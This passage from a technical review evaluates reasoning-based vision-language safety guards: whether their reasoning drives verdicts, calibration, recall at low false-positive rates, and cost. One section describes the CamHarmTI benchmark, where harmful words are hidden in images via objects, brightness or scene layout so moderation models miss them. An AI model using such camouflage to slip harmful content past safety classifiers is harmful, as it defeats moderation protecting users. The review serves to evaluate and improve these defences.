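Na also gives a theoretical argument. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the correct label and $R$ the reasoning. The guard writes $R$ from $X$ and some random sampling, so $R$ can't reveal anything about $Y$ to someone who already has $X$. In the notation of information theory,

$$I(Y; R \mid X) = 0,$$

which means that the reasoning and the correct label share no information beyond what the input already contains.

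Na acknowledges that reasoning can still be useful even though it adds no information. Working out 17 × 24 on paper adds no information either, since the two numbers already determine their product, but it makes the product much easier to compute. A guard could benefit in the same way by writing down what a picture shows and then using that description.

To rule this out, Na considers the verdict $\hat{y}_0$ that the guard would give from the input alone. If the final verdict matches $\hat{y}_0$ with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, reasoning can correct the first verdict on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs. Na uses the 5.08% from the resampling test as a measure of $\epsilon$.

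The argument is valid, but resampling doesn't measure what it requires. Resampling compares only verdicts given after reasoning and never obtains $\hat{y}_0$. Suppose a guard would classify the skunk meme as harmless if it answered immediately, but every chain it writes leads to "harmful". Resampling would find no changed verdicts, even though reasoning had reversed the immediate verdict every time. The result therefore doesn't rule out that reasoning makes the decision easier.

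### Cutting or corrupting the reasoning

Two other experiments could help distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could cut the reasoning short, make the guard answer at once, and check whether the verdict matches the one it gives after the full chain. They could also corrupt the reasoning, for example by changing its description of the picture, and let the guard continue. If the verdict stayed the same in both experiments, the reasoning would probably accompany the verdict without determining it.

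The drawback of removing the whole chain is that a guard trained only to reason first may answer badly simply because the format is unfamiliar. Sreedhar and colleagues avoided this problem by training their text-only guard both with and without reasoning. Its average scores were nearly equal in the two modes, though individual verdicts may still have differed.

Text-only experiments suggest that a single chain of reasoning can contain both steps that affect the answer and steps that have little or no effect on it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), a study of maths problems, locates the point in each chain after which the model would already give its final answer if stopped. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, corrupting the reasoning before that point did far more damage than corrupting the reasoning after it. After that point, the model often seemed to recheck its answer, but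 these passages had little or no effect on the result.

The effect of written reasoning on the verdict may also depend on how difficult the input is. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) altered a text-only model's reasoning about safety and tracked an internal signal of unsafe content. The alteration changed the signal for many steps in hard cases, but in easy cases the signal soon returned to its original course. If guards behave similarly, their reasoning would seem to have no effect on a benchmark of mostly easy inputs, even if their verdicts on the hard inputs depended on it.

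Corruption tests can mislead too. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), also text-only, argues that they often measure whether a model copies an answer stated in the chain rather than whether it follows the argument. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), researchers kept a navigation model's reasoning plausible but reversed the direction in its conclusion, and its performance collapsed. They conclude that the model follows its reasoning, but a model that only copied the last direction it wrote would have failed in the same way. For a guard, a better test would change a premise, such as who is in the picture, and delete any sentence that states the verdict.

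### False statements about a picture

Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, ran a corruption test on ten open vision-language models that reason before answering. They started the model's reasoning with one false sentence about the image, such as one giving the wrong colour for a wall, and let the model continue. As a control, they used a neutral sentence about examining the image carefully. They counted only questions that the model answered correctly both with no inserted sentence and with a true one.

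The table shows percentages averaged across the ten models. The last column shows results with the image replaced by a text passage containing the same facts, and covers only the questions each model could answer in both forms.

| Questions | Right after a neutral sentence | Right after a false sentence | Gave the answer implied by the false sentence | Right after a false sentence, with text instead of an image |
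|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 94.3 | 49.8 | 46.0 | 86 |
| Charts | 96.0 | 69.1 | 19.8 | 79 |
| Maths problems shown as images | 93.6 | 77.6 | 14.3 | 87 |

On everyday scenes, a single false sentence roughly halved accuracy, even though the image was available throughout. Uncertainty about the image doesn't explain the drop, because the models gave the right answer only 47.5% of the time even on questions they answered with a probability above 0.99 without the false sentence. The models differed widely, from 84.0% for Gemma-4-26B to 16.2% for ERNIE-4.5-VL.

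Copying could explain much of the effect on everyday scenes, where the false sentence often amounts to the answer. It is a less likely explanation for the effect on charts, because most chart questions needed several steps and the false value was only one input. Models recovered on 67.7% of these multi-step questions, compared with 74.4% of questions whose answer could be read directly from the chart.

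The written text can therefore control the answer, at least when someone else inserts it, so a verdict that is stable under resampling may still depend on the text. If a guard starts by describing a photo of a skunk as roses, the rest of its reasoning may follow from that mistake. If all five chains start with the same wrong description, the verdict will be stable because it depends on that description. But the experiment doesn't show that the reasoning a model writes for itself makes its answers better.

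In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026), the models' own reasoning had a similar effect. The researchers asked spatial questions about pairs of nearly identical images with opposite answers. They kept the reasoning a model had written for one image, removed its concluding sentence and swapped in the other image. Swapping the image shifted Qwen3-VL-32B's answers by 92.8 points when it answered directly, but by only 0.1 points when its earlier reasoning was in place. Some of this effect came from the model copying its earlier conclusion, which it often spread over several sentences. Removing the conclusion more strictly raised the shift to 24.2 points, still far below the shift without the reasoning.

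As a remedy, Lyu and colleagues tried prompting the models to check the image, but the models then rejected true statements as well. Fine-tuning on examples of recovery from a false statement worked better, and the improvement carried over to a wording not in the training data. A guard model could receive similar training, with false descriptions of memes instead of wrong colours.

### Attention at the moment of the verdict

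Na's second argument is that GuardReasoner-VL-3B's written reasoning is unlikely to help it judge an image, because the reasoning barely uses the image. To compute each new token, the model takes a weighted mixture of information from earlier tokens. The weights, called attention, add up to 100%. When GuardReasoner-VL-3B gives its verdict, about 6% of its attention goes to image tokens, compared with 47% if it spread its attention evenly over all tokens.

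The low figure is weak evidence for that. By the time of the verdict, the guard may already have described the image in its reasoning, so it can get the visual information from there. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) supports this possibility. It found that stopping a model from processing image tokens beyond a certain layer harmed its written reasoning more than its one-token answers, and harmed its description of the image most. The model needed the image mainly while writing that description, a stage that Na's measurement leaves out.

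An even spread is also a poor standard, because most of an image's many tokens may show background. A guard could concentrate on the few that matter and still give the image a small share.

Na acknowledges that a low share of attention on the image doesn't prove that the model didn't use it. A high share wouldn't show that the model used the image well, either. The models in Lyu and colleagues' experiment attended to the right object even when they went along with the false sentence. In an example from *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), a model attended to the food items that differed between two images but wrote that the images were identical.

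Na also tested how well a simple separator, which reduces the guard's internal state at the verdict to a single number, could tell harmful inputs from harmless ones. Its AUROC was 90.9% on text and 75.0% on images. So the internal state distinguishes harmful images less clearly, at least when reduced to one number. This could reflect poor vision, inconsistent labels, or images whose harm depends on context the guard doesn't have.

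Na favors the frozen vision encoder as the explanation but did not test this by unfreezing it. Adding a trainable visual path to ResponseGuard didn't improve its overall score. Na takes that as a sign that the guard needs a stronger encoder, but the result is also consistent with a problem elsewhere in the model.

### When longer reasoning makes perception worse

In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) cut short the reasoning of three vision-language models: R1-OneVision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1. They stopped each model at commas, full stops or line breaks and told it to answer immediately, which they call an early decision. They repeated this at different points to track accuracy from no reasoning to the full chain.

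Accuracy rose at first, then levelled off and sometimes fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual detail, it ended more than two points below its peak, which erased most of the gain from reasoning. The decline was smaller on maths and logic problems.

Tian and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the mistakes that Vision-R1 made after full reasoning. Just over 55% were errors of perception, such as misreading a chart, and 33% were errors of logic. Perception errors that early decisions could recover made up about 32% of all mistakes. The researchers conclude that the model often perceives the image correctly at first but reaches a wrong answer through further reasoning.

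That figure is generous, because a mistake counts as recoverable if the model gives the right answer at any earlier stopping point, and with enough attempts some answers will be right by luck. With one fixed stopping point instead, early decisions recovered between 4.5% and 8.8% of mistakes. Tian's slides on *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* illustrate the problem with a model asked to count white cats. It correctly answers four when stopped after describing two of them, but wrongly answers five after describing them all. The model may have seen four cats from the start, or it may have guessed.

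The paper's explanation is "visual forgetting", in which the share of attention on the image falls to a negligible level as the reasoning grows. Part of this fall is automatic because attention is also divided among the new tokens. If attention were spread evenly and 500 of 1,000 input tokens belonged to the image, 250 tokens of reasoning would lower the image's share from 50% to 40%. The reported fall to almost nothing is much larger, but it is evidence only about attention.

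Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers showed the model the image again at four points in its reasoning. This raised final accuracy by about 1.5 points, more than inserting a sentence such as "I have to look back" did. Showing the image again changes what the model can draw on, so the gain supports the idea that the model was making too little use of the image.

### Training a model to keep using the image

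Tian and colleagues' remedy is Vision-Anchored Policy Optimization (VAPO), a version of GRPO that checks perception during the reasoning. For each training image, GPT-5 writes 20 short claims, half true and half false, without seeing the question. The training software cuts the model's reasoning at random points and asks whether one of the claims is correct. If $s_k$ is 1 for a right judgment and 0 for a wrong one, the perception score is

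$$R_{\text{perc}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = e^{1.5\,a_k/T},$$

where $a_k/T$ is how far through the reasoning the check falls. A check at the very end counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start. The model receives a tenth of this score on top of its usual reward, but only if its final answer is right. Otherwise it could earn reward by writing almost nothing and judging the claims well.

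Before this training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged claims less accurately as its reasoning went on, until it was close to guessing. After the training, its accuracy stayed at around 90% throughout. The trained model averaged 55.9% accuracy across ten benchmarks, compared with 51.5% for ordinary GRPO on the same data.

Other versions help show where the gain comes from. In a smaller experiment, using the claims as checks raised accuracy by 2.0 points, while turning them into extra training questions raised it by only 0.3. The researchers also tried a version that rewarded the model for attention to the image, which averaged 51.8% on six benchmarks, against 51.6% for ordinary GRPO and 56.0% for the version with claims. More attention to the image brought almost no benefit, which is further reason to be cautious about Na's 6%.

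The benchmarks cover maths, charts and general questions about images, so these results may not carry over to moderation. The reasoning is similar in length, though, with Vision-R1 averaging 291 tokens and GuardReasoner-VL-3B 238. ExPO-HM writes only about 52 tokens on yes-or-no questions, which leaves far fewer over which it could lose track of the image. Making a guard give its verdict early would be an easy test to run, and would also show at what point the verdict becomes fixed.

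Measuring the accuracy of final answers can't replace such checks. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) documents models that answer correctly after misdescribing the image, and others that answer wrongly after describing it accurately. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, studied models that include pieces of the image in their reasoning. They found that these visual parts were often unfaithful, and attribute this to rewards that check only whether the parts appear, not whether they are correct. GuardReasoner-VL's reward has a similar gap.

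### Harm that models fail to see

Reasoning can't make up for a detail that the model doesn't detect in the image. *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces CamHarmTI, a benchmark of more than 4,500 harmful posts, each with a word hidden in the picture. In one post, the people and objects in a family beach scene form the word "die". The image also contains the words "hope for a quick", and its caption is cheerful.

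The benchmark hides words in three ways. Some words are made of recognisable objects, such as seashells, some are slight changes in brightness, and some are visible only in the arrangement of the whole scene. The table shows how often people and models recognised the hidden word, in percent. "Plain" means black text on a white background.

| | Plain | Objects | Brightness | Whole scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
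| People told to look for a word | – | 97.0 | 98.3 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 90.6 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.7 | 84.4 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| Grok 4 | 97.7 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100.0 | 70.4 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a fine-tuned encoder | – | 97.8 | 76.4 | 89.3 |

None of the 12 models recognised more than 2.1% of the words in whole scenes. (The paper's abstract gives that figure for GPT-4o, but the detailed results give it for LLaVA-1.5-7B.) People also did less well when they hadn't been told about hidden words, judging 64% to 71% of the whole-scene posts harmful, depending on whether they used a computer or a phone.

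Li and colleagues did not compare the same model with reasoning on and off. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 are thinking models, but they recognised only 0.3% and 1.0% of the words in whole scenes, so whatever reasoning they did was of little use. The prompt asked for the text in the image first, then the verdict and then an explanation, so the visible explanation came too late to help. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, especially if they can resize an image while they reason. Shrinking the images helped the tested models, probably because it removes fine detail and leaves the overall shape.

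Some models called a post harmful without reading the hidden word. LLaVA-1.5-13B recognised 0.4% of the words in whole scenes but judged 38.9% of the posts harmful. Every post in the benchmark is harmful, so a model that flags posts readily gets credit for these verdicts even though it can't have based them on the hidden message. If it explained such a verdict to a moderator, it would have to cite something else.

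Adding three worked examples to the prompt barely changed recognition for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. For two other models, the published scores with and without examples are identical in every column, which looks like an error. Fine-tuning worked far better. Li and colleagues trained only the vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 500 posts of each kind and left its language model unchanged. Recognition in whole scenes rose from 0.5% to 89.3%, and the share of those posts that the model judged harmful rose from 30.9% to 87.6%. Some of that 87.6% may reflect indiscriminate flagging, since the test has no harmless posts. The gain in recognition is strong evidence that the encoder was the obstacle for these images. Na's explanation of the image gap still needs this kind of experiment.

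## Recall when few false alarms are allowed

Because harmful posts are rare, a platform often sets a limit on false alarms first, then tries to catch as much harm as possible within that limit. To do this, it needs a score for each item so that it can adjust the threshold for flagging. Accuracy and F1 usually describe performance only at the default threshold, and a model that does well there can do badly at a stricter one.

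### How a verdict becomes a score

A guard that writes its verdict as text still computes a probability for each possible next word, and the platform can use that probability as a harm score. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, a text-only study from Apple, read the score in the same way with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, their software adds the opening of the answer, up to the point where the verdict belongs, and reads the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe". With reasoning, the model first finishes its chain of thought, and then the software adds the same opening. The score is

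$$s = \frac{P(\text{Unsafe})}{P(\text{Safe}) + P(\text{Unsafe})}.$$

The default is to flag anything that scores above 0.5. The researchers raise this threshold until the false positive rate falls to 1%, then measure recall.

The researchers tested three groups of models. The first was a version of Llama-3-8B that they fine-tuned on the GuardReasoner data, which include written reasoning. The second was five general-purpose models from the Llama and Qwen2.5 families, which reasoned only when prompted to. The third was three thinking models, whose reasoning they switched off with empty think tags. The safety tests cover users' requests and assistants' responses from datasets such as ToxicChat, BeaverTails and WildGuard. The researchers also tested hallucination detection, in which a model checks whether a given text supports an answer.

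### Higher accuracy, lower recall

The table gives averages over the safety tests, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Recall at 1% false positives (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 76.9 → 80.6 | 40.0 → 13.8 |
| Llama-3-1B | 54.5 → 65.8 | 21.7 → 3.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0 → 77.7 | 31.8 → 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.6 → 78.9 | 33.5 → 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.4 → 81.9 | 32.6 → 30.4 |
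| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.5 → 81.8 | 36.1 → 24.1 |
| QwQ-32B (thinking) | 80.4 → 80.6 | 31.7 → 8.1 |
| K2-Think (thinking) | 81.7 → 82.4 | 39.8 → 16.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled (thinking) | 81.9 → 80.2 | 39.9 → 22.3 |

Reasoning raised accuracy in seven of the nine models, mostly by a point or two, and lowered recall at 1% false positives in all nine. The thinking models lost about 22 points of recall on average, compared with about 9 for the general-purpose models without fine-tuning.

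The fine-tuned model's recall was lower with reasoning on all nine safety tests, and it fell to zero on HarmBench and XSTest. A drop on all nine is hard to explain as noise, although results for single tests are noisy. A 1% limit on a set of 400 harmless items allows only four false alarms, so one additional confident mistake can move the threshold a long way.

Fine-tuning seems to have created most of the gap between Llama-3-8B's recall with and without reasoning. Before fine-tuning, the model caught 31.8% without reasoning and 29.5% with it, a gap of 2.3 points. Afterward, it caught 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it. A likely reason is that every reasoning chain in the training data leads to the label that follows it. The model can therefore predict the label from the chain almost perfectly, and fine-tuning rewards it for putting nearly all the probability on that label. At test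 time, the model writes its own chains and is just as certain of the label when the chain is wrong.

The safety averages don't support Chegini and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning works better once a platform can accept more false alarms, though some of their hallucination tests do. At 5% false positives, all nine models still caught more without reasoning. At 15%, which the researchers report only for the five general-purpose models, four did slightly or clearly better without reasoning and one was level. The accuracy gains from reasoning may therefore reflect the default threshold more than how well the model separates harmful from harmless items. Llama-3-1B is the clearest case. Without reasoning, its accuracy was only 54.5%, but its AUROC was 0.801, compared with 0.733 with reasoning. It ranked the items better without reasoning but had a badly placed threshold, which a platform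 could fix by moving it.

### One million posts

Suppose a platform checks one million posts, of which 1%, or 10,000, are harmful. The table applies the fine-tuned model's average rates.

| Threshold | False alarms | Harmful posts caught without reasoning | Harmful posts caught with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% false positives | 990 | 1,980 | 370 |
| 1% false positives | 9,900 | 4,000 | 1,380 |
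| 5% false positives | 49,500 | 6,260 | 4,600 |
| Default with reasoning (15.3%) | about 151,500 | – | 7,690 |

At a 1% false positive rate, both modes produce 9,900 false alarms, but the model catches 4,000 harmful posts if it answers at once and 1,380 if it reasons first. About 29% of the flagged posts are harmful without reasoning, compared with 12% with it. At its default threshold, the reasoning mode catches 76.9% of the harmful posts, but moderators would have to review about 159,000 flagged posts, of which fewer than 5% are harmful.

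A real platform would not get exactly these numbers, because the test items are requests to AI assistants and their responses, and many of the harmless ones were chosen to look suspicious. Chegini and colleagues also set a separate threshold for each test set before averaging the results, whereas a platform may have to use one threshold for all content.

### Why mistakes end up among the highest scores

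With reasoning, most of the fine-tuned model's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even for items it got wrong. Without reasoning, more scores were between 0.3 and 0.7, and the mistakes tended to be less confident. By default, the reasoning mode flags 15.3% of harmless items. Reducing that to 1% requires a threshold that excludes about 14 of every 15 of these false alarms. If the false alarms and most of the harmful items all score 0.99, a threshold that excludes the false alarms also excludes those harmful items.

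To see where the confidence comes from, the researchers stopped the reasoning after each token and read the score. In one example from ToxicChat, the model's estimated probability that a harmless request was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% by the end of the chain. The average probability over many false alarms rose in the same way for several models.

That average is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers only harmless items that the model ended up flagging. Their final probability was always above 0.5, so some rise would appear even if confidence went up and down at random. A better test would compare right and wrong answers.

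Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, made that comparison in vision-language models, using general questions about images instead of moderation. Confidence rose at nearly the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong. They attribute this to the reasoning settling on an answer before the model formally gives it. The answer is then easy to predict from the preceding text, so its probability mostly measures agreement with that text. In the notation used earlier, the score is $\pi(d \mid e, x)$, the probability of the decision given one particular explanation, so it doesn't account for the chance that the model would have written a different explanation.

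They tested this by editing Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's reasoning chains on questions that need outside knowledge. They replaced every mention of the final answer in the chain with a blank, kept the answer itself fixed and recomputed its probability. They then measured how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 a perfect one. The score was 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. Blanking out the answer raised it to 0.475, while blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Longer chains went with lower confidence, so length wasn't the cause of the drop.

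Accuracy and ranking can move in opposite directions, as they did for the same model on MathVista, a benchmark of visual maths problems. A reasoning prompt raised accuracy from 63.6% to 70.4% but lowered the ranking score from 0.432 to 0.219. The thinking version reached 80.3% accuracy with a ranking score of 0.011, so its confidence was almost useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

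Similar evidence comes from text-only models that grade other models' answers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that reasoning concentrates a grader's probability on fewer scores, and that removing the reasoning spreads the probability out and often improves the grades.

### Other ways to get a score

A platform could instead ask the model how confident it is. Chegini and colleagues had QwQ-32B give a confidence score from 0 to 100 with its verdict, and compared that score with the token probability from the same prompt. The figures are average recall at a 1% false positive rate.

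| Score | Without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 30.6 | 16.8 |
| Stated confidence | 10.0 | 15.5 |

Reasoning improved recall from stated confidence, but only to about half that of token probability without reasoning. On several test sets, stated confidence caught nothing. The two scores ranked items in a broadly similar order, so the researchers attribute the gap to the coarseness of the stated numbers. If a model gives 3% of the harmless items a confidence of 95 and never goes higher, any threshold will flag either at least 3% of them or nothing, so a 1% limit can't be used. The prompt also affected recall, which for token probability with reasoning was 16.8% in this test, compared with 8.1% under the ordinary prompt.

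Another prompt included an instruction to answer "unsafe" only if at least 90% certain. On ToxicChat, this raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%, and K2-Think's from 35.9% to 55.0%. Overall, the models still did better without reasoning.

Averaging the scores from the two modes worked well for hallucination detection. On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, QwQ-32B caught 26.6% of the unsupported answers without reasoning, 70.6% with reasoning and 79.2% with the averaged scores. Reasoning did well there because it wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the supported answers even before the 1% limit on false alarms was applied, so it had few confident mistakes that made the limit hard to meet. Polarized scores would matter much less for a guard that made so few false alarms.

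Averaging brought no such gain on the safety tests. Across the five general-purpose models, mean recall at 1% false positives was 30.6% for the combined score and 31.1% without reasoning. Accuracy at the default threshold was 77.9% for the combined score and 77.2% with reasoning alone. A platform that also cares about this accuracy therefore gains slightly from combining the modes, but it has to run the reasoning on every item.

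Welch and colleagues recommend sampling ten answers and using the share that agree as the score. Reasoning raised this measure's ranking score from 0.345 to 0.684 on MathVista, but lowered it from 0.525 to 0.264 on a test of recognising pet breeds, which may be closer to moderation than solving maths problems is. Agreement is also a coarse score, since ten yes-or-no verdicts can produce only eleven values. GuardReasoner-VL-3B's resampled verdicts rarely differ, so most of its items would tie at the lowest or highest value.

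### Scores from vision-language guards

The multimodal evidence comes mainly from *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, which examined the scores of GuardReasoner-VL-3B. The guard's verdict-token probabilities were at zero or one 99.8% of the time, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false-positive rate. This matches what Chegini and colleagues found for text.

Rounding might explain some of the loss. Na ran the models in bfloat16, a number format with so few digits that the largest value below one is about 0.996. If the probabilities were also in that format, a score of 0.999 would have been rounded to exactly one, and the raw values from which the model computes its probabilities might still separate some of the tied items. But rounding is unlikely to explain all of the loss. Chegini and colleagues plotted QwQ-32B's scores on a scale that keeps such differences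 visible, and reasoning still pushed more harmless items to the very top.

ResponseGuard, which writes no reasoning, has scores spread over the whole range, and they are well calibrated. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so that verdicts given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. To measure it, researchers sort $N$ predictions into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

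$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|,$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ predictions with accuracy $\text{acc}(b)$ and average confidence $\text{conf}(b)$. If a bin's predictions have an average confidence of 90% and only 70% of them are right, that bin contributes a gap of 20 points, weighted by its size. ResponseGuard's error is 4.3%, and rescaling all its scores with a single constant reduces it to 1.5%. Its confidence is also informative about mistakes. When Na set aside the half of the cases with the lowest confidence, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%, and on images from 20.1% to 8.4%.

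Good calibration doesn't guarantee good recall at 1% false positives. As Na points out in the LeanGuard study, that recall depends only on the order of the scores, which rescaling doesn't change. Na does not report ResponseGuard's recall at 1%, so the multimodal comparison lacks the most important number. For text, recall at that limit was 44.8% for LeanGuard and 10.1% for a reasoning guard. That gap is wider than the one Chegini and colleagues measured in their fine-tuned model, but LeanGuard and the reasoning guard differ in architecture as well as in reasoning.

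Guards that give a verdict without reasoning can also have unreliable confidence. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared several text-only guards and found that two strong classifiers of this kind, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, had less reliable confidence than its own LLaDA-Guard, whose average calibration error was 8.75%. Qwen3Guard also made considerably more mistakes at over 90% confidence than LLaDA-Guard did.

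### Whether training can repair the scores

ExPO-HM is the main evidence that a model can reason and still have better confidence scores. Its reward favours certainty when the verdict is right and doubt when it is wrong. Mei and colleagues report calibration error and the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability given to the correct label and 1:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1 - p_i)^2.$$

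A model that always gives the correct label a probability of 1 scores 0, and one that always gives it a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25. All the models in the table reason before giving their verdict.

| Training | 3B: Brier | 3B: calibration error (%) | 7B: Brier | 7B: calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.590 | 52.5 | 0.335 | 30.1 |
| SFT on labels | 0.534 | 48.6 | 0.282 | 23.4 |
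| Plain GRPO | 0.441 | 39.4 | 0.287 | 22.1 |
| ExPO-HM | 0.283 | 23.2 | 0.214 | 16.0 |

The 3B model's score falls from 0.441 with plain GRPO to 0.283 with ExPO-HM, a large improvement. Mei and colleagues highlight the larger fall from 0.590, which is the untrained model's score. The improvement over plain GRPO shows that training can make a reasoning model's confidence more trustworthy. The entropy reward may not be responsible, because ExPO-HM also differs from plain GRPO in its warm-up and the order of its questions.

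The final scores still aren't good. The 3B model's Brier score of 0.283 is worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time, and its calibration error is several times ResponseGuard's, though on different data. Much of the improvement may also come from making fewer mistakes, because a model that is nearly always certain has a Brier score close to its error rate. Judging by its F1 scores on Hateful Memes, the 7B model's error rate was roughly 34% before training, 25% after either SFT or GRPO, and 19% after ExPO-HM, and its Brier scores follow the same pattern.

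Mei and colleagues did not report recall at low false-positive rates, so nobody knows whether ExPO-HM fixes the problem that Chegini and colleagues found. There is reason to doubt it, because ExPO-HM is very confident even when it is wrong. The average conditional decision entropy of its wrong verdicts is 0.048 bits, which corresponds to a confidence of about 99.5%, compared with about 96% for plain GRPO. ExPO-HM is better calibrated than plain GRPO because it is right more often, but its scores are more extreme, and its remaining mistakes could still have some of the highest scores. The Hateful Memes test set that Mei and colleagues used would give only a rough answer, because a 1% false-positive rate on its 500 harmless memes is only five false alarms.

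Other researchers have trained vision-language models to state their confidence more accurately, though not for moderation. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) used reinforcement learning to make a model report separately its confidence in its reading of the image and in its reasoning. This improved calibration and accuracy across thirteen benchmarks. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested models trained with this and similar methods, and found that their stated confidence still depended little on their written reasoning, especially the parts about the image. Substituting a different answer often left the stated confidence largely unchanged. A guard trained this way could therefore report confidence that is right on average but doesn't drop when it misreads a particular image.

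## The cost of reasoning and ways to use less of it

A platform pays for the extra computation that reasoning requires, whether or not the reasoning improves the verdict. Each token a model writes takes a forward pass (one run through all its layers), and the next pass can't start until the model has chosen that token. A guard that writes $|c|$ tokens of reasoning before a one-token verdict therefore needs $|c|+1$ passes in a row, while a label-only guard needs one.

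In practice, models store their intermediate results for earlier tokens, so each later pass processes only the newest token and takes less compute than reading the whole input. If every pass took as much compute as reading the whole input, reasoning would multiply the compute by at least $|c|+1$. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports times measured on one RTX A6000, a workstation graphics processor (GPU). GuardReasoner-VL-3B wrote about 238 tokens per verdict and took a median of 10.12 seconds. ResponseGuard-2B took 67.6 milliseconds, about 150 times less.

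An image adds a fixed 88 milliseconds. If that applies to both guards, the other guard takes closer to 66 times as long as ResponseGuard on items with an image, because the extra time more than doubles ResponseGuard's total but barely changes the other guard's.

Suppose a platform runs each guard on a million text items, one at a time. At these speeds, the reasoning guard would need about 117 days on one GPU and ResponseGuard about 19 hours, or 43 hours if every item had an image. The reasoning guard's true total would be higher if a few very long chains pulled its average above the median. A platform that pays by the token would also pay for 238 million output tokens, which would come to $238 at an assumed price of $1 per million.

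### What faster serving would change

The work would take less than 117 days on a server that processes many items together. A GPU has to read all of the model's weights from memory to generate each token. A 3-billion-parameter model takes up about 6 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, and an RTX A6000 can read about 768 gigabytes per second, so each token takes at least about 8 milliseconds. The measured time works out to about 43 milliseconds per token, so much of the delay probably came from software overhead, which better serving software could reduce.

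Batching helps further because a GPU working on 32 items at once produces 32 tokens each time it reads the weights, instead of one. A label-only guard gains less from batching because it already processes all its input tokens in a single pass.

The amount of arithmetic, which grows with the number of tokens processed and the size of the model, gives a rough idea of how far the ratio could fall. For a 500-token input, the reasoning guard processes 738 tokens with 3 billion parameters and ResponseGuard processes 500 with 2 billion, so the reasoning guard does only about 2.2 times as much arithmetic. On a well-run server, the ratio would probably be between 2 and 150, depending on the hardware, batch size and input length.

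Batching makes a queue of posts cheaper to process, but it doesn't remove the wait for any one item. Even at 8 milliseconds per token, generating 238 tokens takes almost two seconds. That delay hardly matters for a post in a review queue, but it does when someone is waiting for an AI assistant to reply.

### Checking an answer while the assistant writes it

Assistants usually display their answers as they write them, so a guard that waits for the finished answer may flag it after the user has read it. ResponseGuard can run each time the assistant completes a sentence. It reads the request, any image and the answer so far, and stops the assistant if the probability of harm reaches a threshold. For a 20-sentence answer, the checks take about 1.4 seconds in total, spread over the time the assistant is writing. At its measured speed, GuardReasoner-VL-3B would need more than three minutes for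 the same checks.

In Na's test, with a threshold of 0.5, ResponseGuard stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished and held back 87.7% of the harmful text. The median stop came 7% of the way into the answer. But the guard interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers. If 100 of 10,000 answers were harmful, it would stop 95 of them and interrupt about 2,820 of the 9,900 harmless ones, which is too many for most assistants.

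Repeated checking is probably part of the problem, since a single false alarm stops the answer. If the checks were independent, a false-alarm rate of 3.3% per sentence would interrupt 28.5% of ten-sentence answers. Real checks overlap heavily because each one rereads the earlier text, so the actual rate per check may well be higher than 3.3%.

Raising the threshold to 0.56 only slightly lowered the share of harmful answers the guard stopped, to 94.3%. Na doesn't say how many harmless answers the guard interrupted at that setting, so it's unclear whether the change helped. A platform could also require two alarms in a row, but the user would then see another sentence.

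According to Na, the early stops happen because harmful answers usually reveal their content in the first sentence or two. But the guard also receives the request as input, and the request may be triggering the stops. If so, screening the request before the assistant started answering would have caught many of the same cases. Testing the guard on harmful requests paired with safe answers would show how much its decisions depend on the answer.

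### Training a model to write less

A less drastic option is to keep the reasoning but shorten it, as Liu and colleagues did in the Eco versions of GuardReasoner-VL and Zhu and colleagues did in GuardReasoner-Omni. GuardReasoner-Omni's penalty for long answers with both labels right is

$$R_{\text{con}} = \beta \tanh\!\left(\frac{\max(0,\, L - L_{\text{target}})}{L_{\text{target}}}\right),$$

where $L$ is the output's length in tokens and $\beta$ is the largest possible penalty. With a target of 200 tokens, a correct answer of 300 tokens would lose 46% of $\beta$, and one of 400 tokens would lose 76%.

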